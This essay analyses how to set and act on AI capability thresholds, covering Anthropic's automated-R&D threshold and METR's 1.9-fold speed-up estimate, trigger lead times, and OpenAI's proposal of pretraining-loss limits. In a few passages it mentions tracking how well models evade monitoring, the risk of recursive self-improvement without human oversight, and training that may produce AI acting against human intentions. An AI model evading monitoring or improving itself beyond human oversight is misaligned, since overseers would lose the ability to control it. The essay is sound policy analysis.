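Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. In February it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

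The most reassuring answer employees could give was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up and concluded that they had misread the threshold or changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used the model without automating any field of research.

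METR also objected that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July has a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses this threshold if its capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

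People soon disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed this early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July. In its November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its assessment of the company, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

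METR's central estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9, just below the threshold of 2. Bot Mutiny gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, so the true speed-up could be on either side of the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already improving unusually fast. Using a slower period as the baseline would have put the estimate well over the threshold.

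A vague threshold does less harm if little follows from crossing it. In February, Anthropic said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive. A false alarm would lead to some unnecessary reporting. If crossing the threshold stopped all training, billions of dollars would depend on whether the figure was 1.9 or 2, and the company would have a strong reason to prefer 1.9.

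### The lead-time problem

A response takes time, so the trigger has to come well before the danger. If a capability doubles every T months and the response takes L months, the capability doubles L/T times before the response is ready. The trigger therefore has to be no higher than:

dangerous level × (1/2)^(L/T)

If the capability doubles every 5 months and the response takes 15 months, the capability doubles three times in that period, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to 3 months, it doubles five times, and the trigger must be set at one thirty-second of that level.

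A government that chose one eighth and then faced the faster pace would get 9 months' warning but need 15. By the time its response was ready, the capability would have reached four times the dangerous level.

Growth rates do change like this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The faster growth began in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

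Progress can also come in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two. For a capability that doubles every 5 months, eight months of progress is roughly a threefold increase. A capability at one eighth of the dangerous level would reach three eighths within two months, and the government would lose six of its 15 months of warning. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend, so someone who had recalculated the doubling time from Mythos alone would have expected too much of Opus 4.7.

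Governments have more control over the response time than over the pace of AI. The table shows how high the trigger can be, as a share of the dangerous level:

| Time the response takes | Capability doubles every 5 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 10 months | 1/4 | about 1/10 |
| 5 months | 1/2 | about 1/3 |

If a government takes 15 months to respond, mistaking a 3-month doubling time for a 5-month one sets the trigger four times too high, compared with about 1.6 times too high if it takes 5 months. A government can shorten its response by passing the law, hiring the inspectors and drafting the orders beforehand, which makes it much less dependent on an accurate forecast.

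The response time also includes measuring the capability and arguing about the result. If evaluators test only once a year, a model could cross the threshold just after a test without anyone noticing for almost 12 months. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

A lower trigger gives more warning but causes more false alarms. If the trigger is set at one thirty-second of the dangerous level, the capability still has to double five times after setting it off, and progress might stall before the capability becomes dangerous.

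It is also unclear what "one eighth of the dangerous level" means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A one-hour time horizon is one eighth of an eight-hour one, but nobody knows whether the longer horizon makes a model eight times as dangerous. Planners can still use the formula if they choose something measurable and judge where on that scale the danger begins. If they set the dangerous level at twice its true value, they lose one doubling time of warning, or 5 months in the slower case. To allow for this error, they can halve the trigger once more.

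### Review or automatic response

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise regular reviews and give people a shared vocabulary.

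This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had committed to act when AI passed a bar exam. It shows that milestones don't change policy by themselves, but not what would have happened if a government had chosen a response and an official to carry it out beforehand.

The best argument for deciding in advance is that people judge thresholds differently once a lot of money depends on the answer. A company that discusses its threshold a week before a launch has a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without verification and enforcement, pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. The purpose of a precise trigger is to limit what managers can decide later, which is partly why companies resist it.

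Agreed thresholds can also help rivals cooperate. Mengesha describes experiments based on climate change, in which players can pay into a common fund to prevent a shared catastrophe. When they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate and understand what is at stake, because each doubts that the others will contribute enough. AI companies don't know exactly where the danger begins either. If they agree on a visible line, each can at least see when the others are supposed to stop, even if the line is somewhat too high or too low. They lose this benefit if nobody can verify who has crossed it.

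Mistakes in either direction have lasting effects. False alarms reduce trust in the system and add to pressure for looser standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. A government can reduce both risks by making only the least disruptive steps automatic. For example, crossing a threshold could immediately give inspectors access to the company and start a 60-day review. Training would then pause after the review unless a named official published reasons for cancelling the pause. Officials could still respond to circumstances, but they couldn't avoid a pause by doing nothing. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers.

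### Testing the approach on AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most important early sign of a fast takeoff. Companies can measure it best, but each has reasons to keep the results private, since publishing them could help competitors or attract regulators. Several companies published some results anyway in late 2026.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, and its internal capability index had been rising steadily, according to Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. The report seems to contradict Koray Kavukcuoglu's November remark about recursive self-improvement, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

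These statements don't necessarily conflict. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than building them alone. AI could be a major factor in a company's gains without speeding them up, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Something may also have changed after October.

An outsider could conclude from Kavukcuoglu's remark that AI does a lot of useful research work at Google DeepMind. But the remark didn't include a rate of progress, so nobody could compare it with a threshold.

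#### Anthropic

METR had far better access to Anthropic. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Even so, METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information because it could speed up other developers.

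Readers of the public version can check the speed-up on the benchmark index more easily than its cause. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up but cited no decisive evidence. METR also estimated a smaller speed-up when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, and the two explanations have different implications for the rest of the industry.

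*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models could also be explained by a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation untenable. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

#### Earlier or firmer evidence

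A threshold of doubled progress may also be reached late. Cotra reasons that AI capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms side, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where their labour and their experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because good ideas become harder to find, she guesses that sustaining the faster pace now takes a labour speed-up of about ten times.

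A trigger tied to researchers' speed would therefore come earlier but be less reliable, because estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely and often rely on the programmers' own reports. The amount of code they ship is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast.

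Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, the share of AI research done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. If it does, outsiders will no longer have to depend on occasional interviews and one-off investigations.

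#### Limits based on training loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on shared limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers wouldn't cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

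Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

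Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also get around such a limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions.

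In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the measure: a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, so AI could quickly catch up with the old trend if someone broke or lifted the limit. Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge compliance. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think the proposal would help, because companies could improve a shared standard once they had one.

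Kaplan would also track the capabilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. With several indicators, someone has to decide how many must cross their thresholds before anyone acts. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real danger. If one crossing is enough, the chance of a false alarm rises to 27 percent, but the chance of a miss falls below 1 percent. If all three must cross, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of a miss rises to 49 percent. It therefore makes sense to start a review when any one of them crosses its threshold, and to require more crossings before a costly response. Real indicators will be less independent, especially if the same companies report all of them.

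### When to stop waiting

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile if the evidence will arrive in time and could change the decision. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a danger is real. A response costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Acting now has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

If the government waits until it knows the answer, it pays for a response only if one is needed, but a late response may prevent less of the loss. If a late response prevents a share q of the loss, waiting is worth 0.3 × (100q − 10) = 30q − 3. Acting now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if q is above about 77 percent.

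Waiting becomes more attractive when the response costs more. If it costs 25 instead of 10, waiting is better whenever a late response would prevent more than about 42 percent of the loss. Unreliable evidence has the opposite effect. In the original example, if the evidence would miss a real danger one time in five, a late response would have to prevent more than 93 percent of the loss for waiting to be better.

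Governments can therefore postpone expensive measures they could carry out quickly, such as halting a training run, while they start cheap preparations that take longer. A 15-month programme to hire inspectors would finish in March 2028 if it began in December 2026, or in March 2029 if the government first waited for one more annual report. If *AI 2027* correctly predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the later date would be more than a year too late.

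A government that delays a decision to wait for clearer evidence may have to decide with worse measurements than it has now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.
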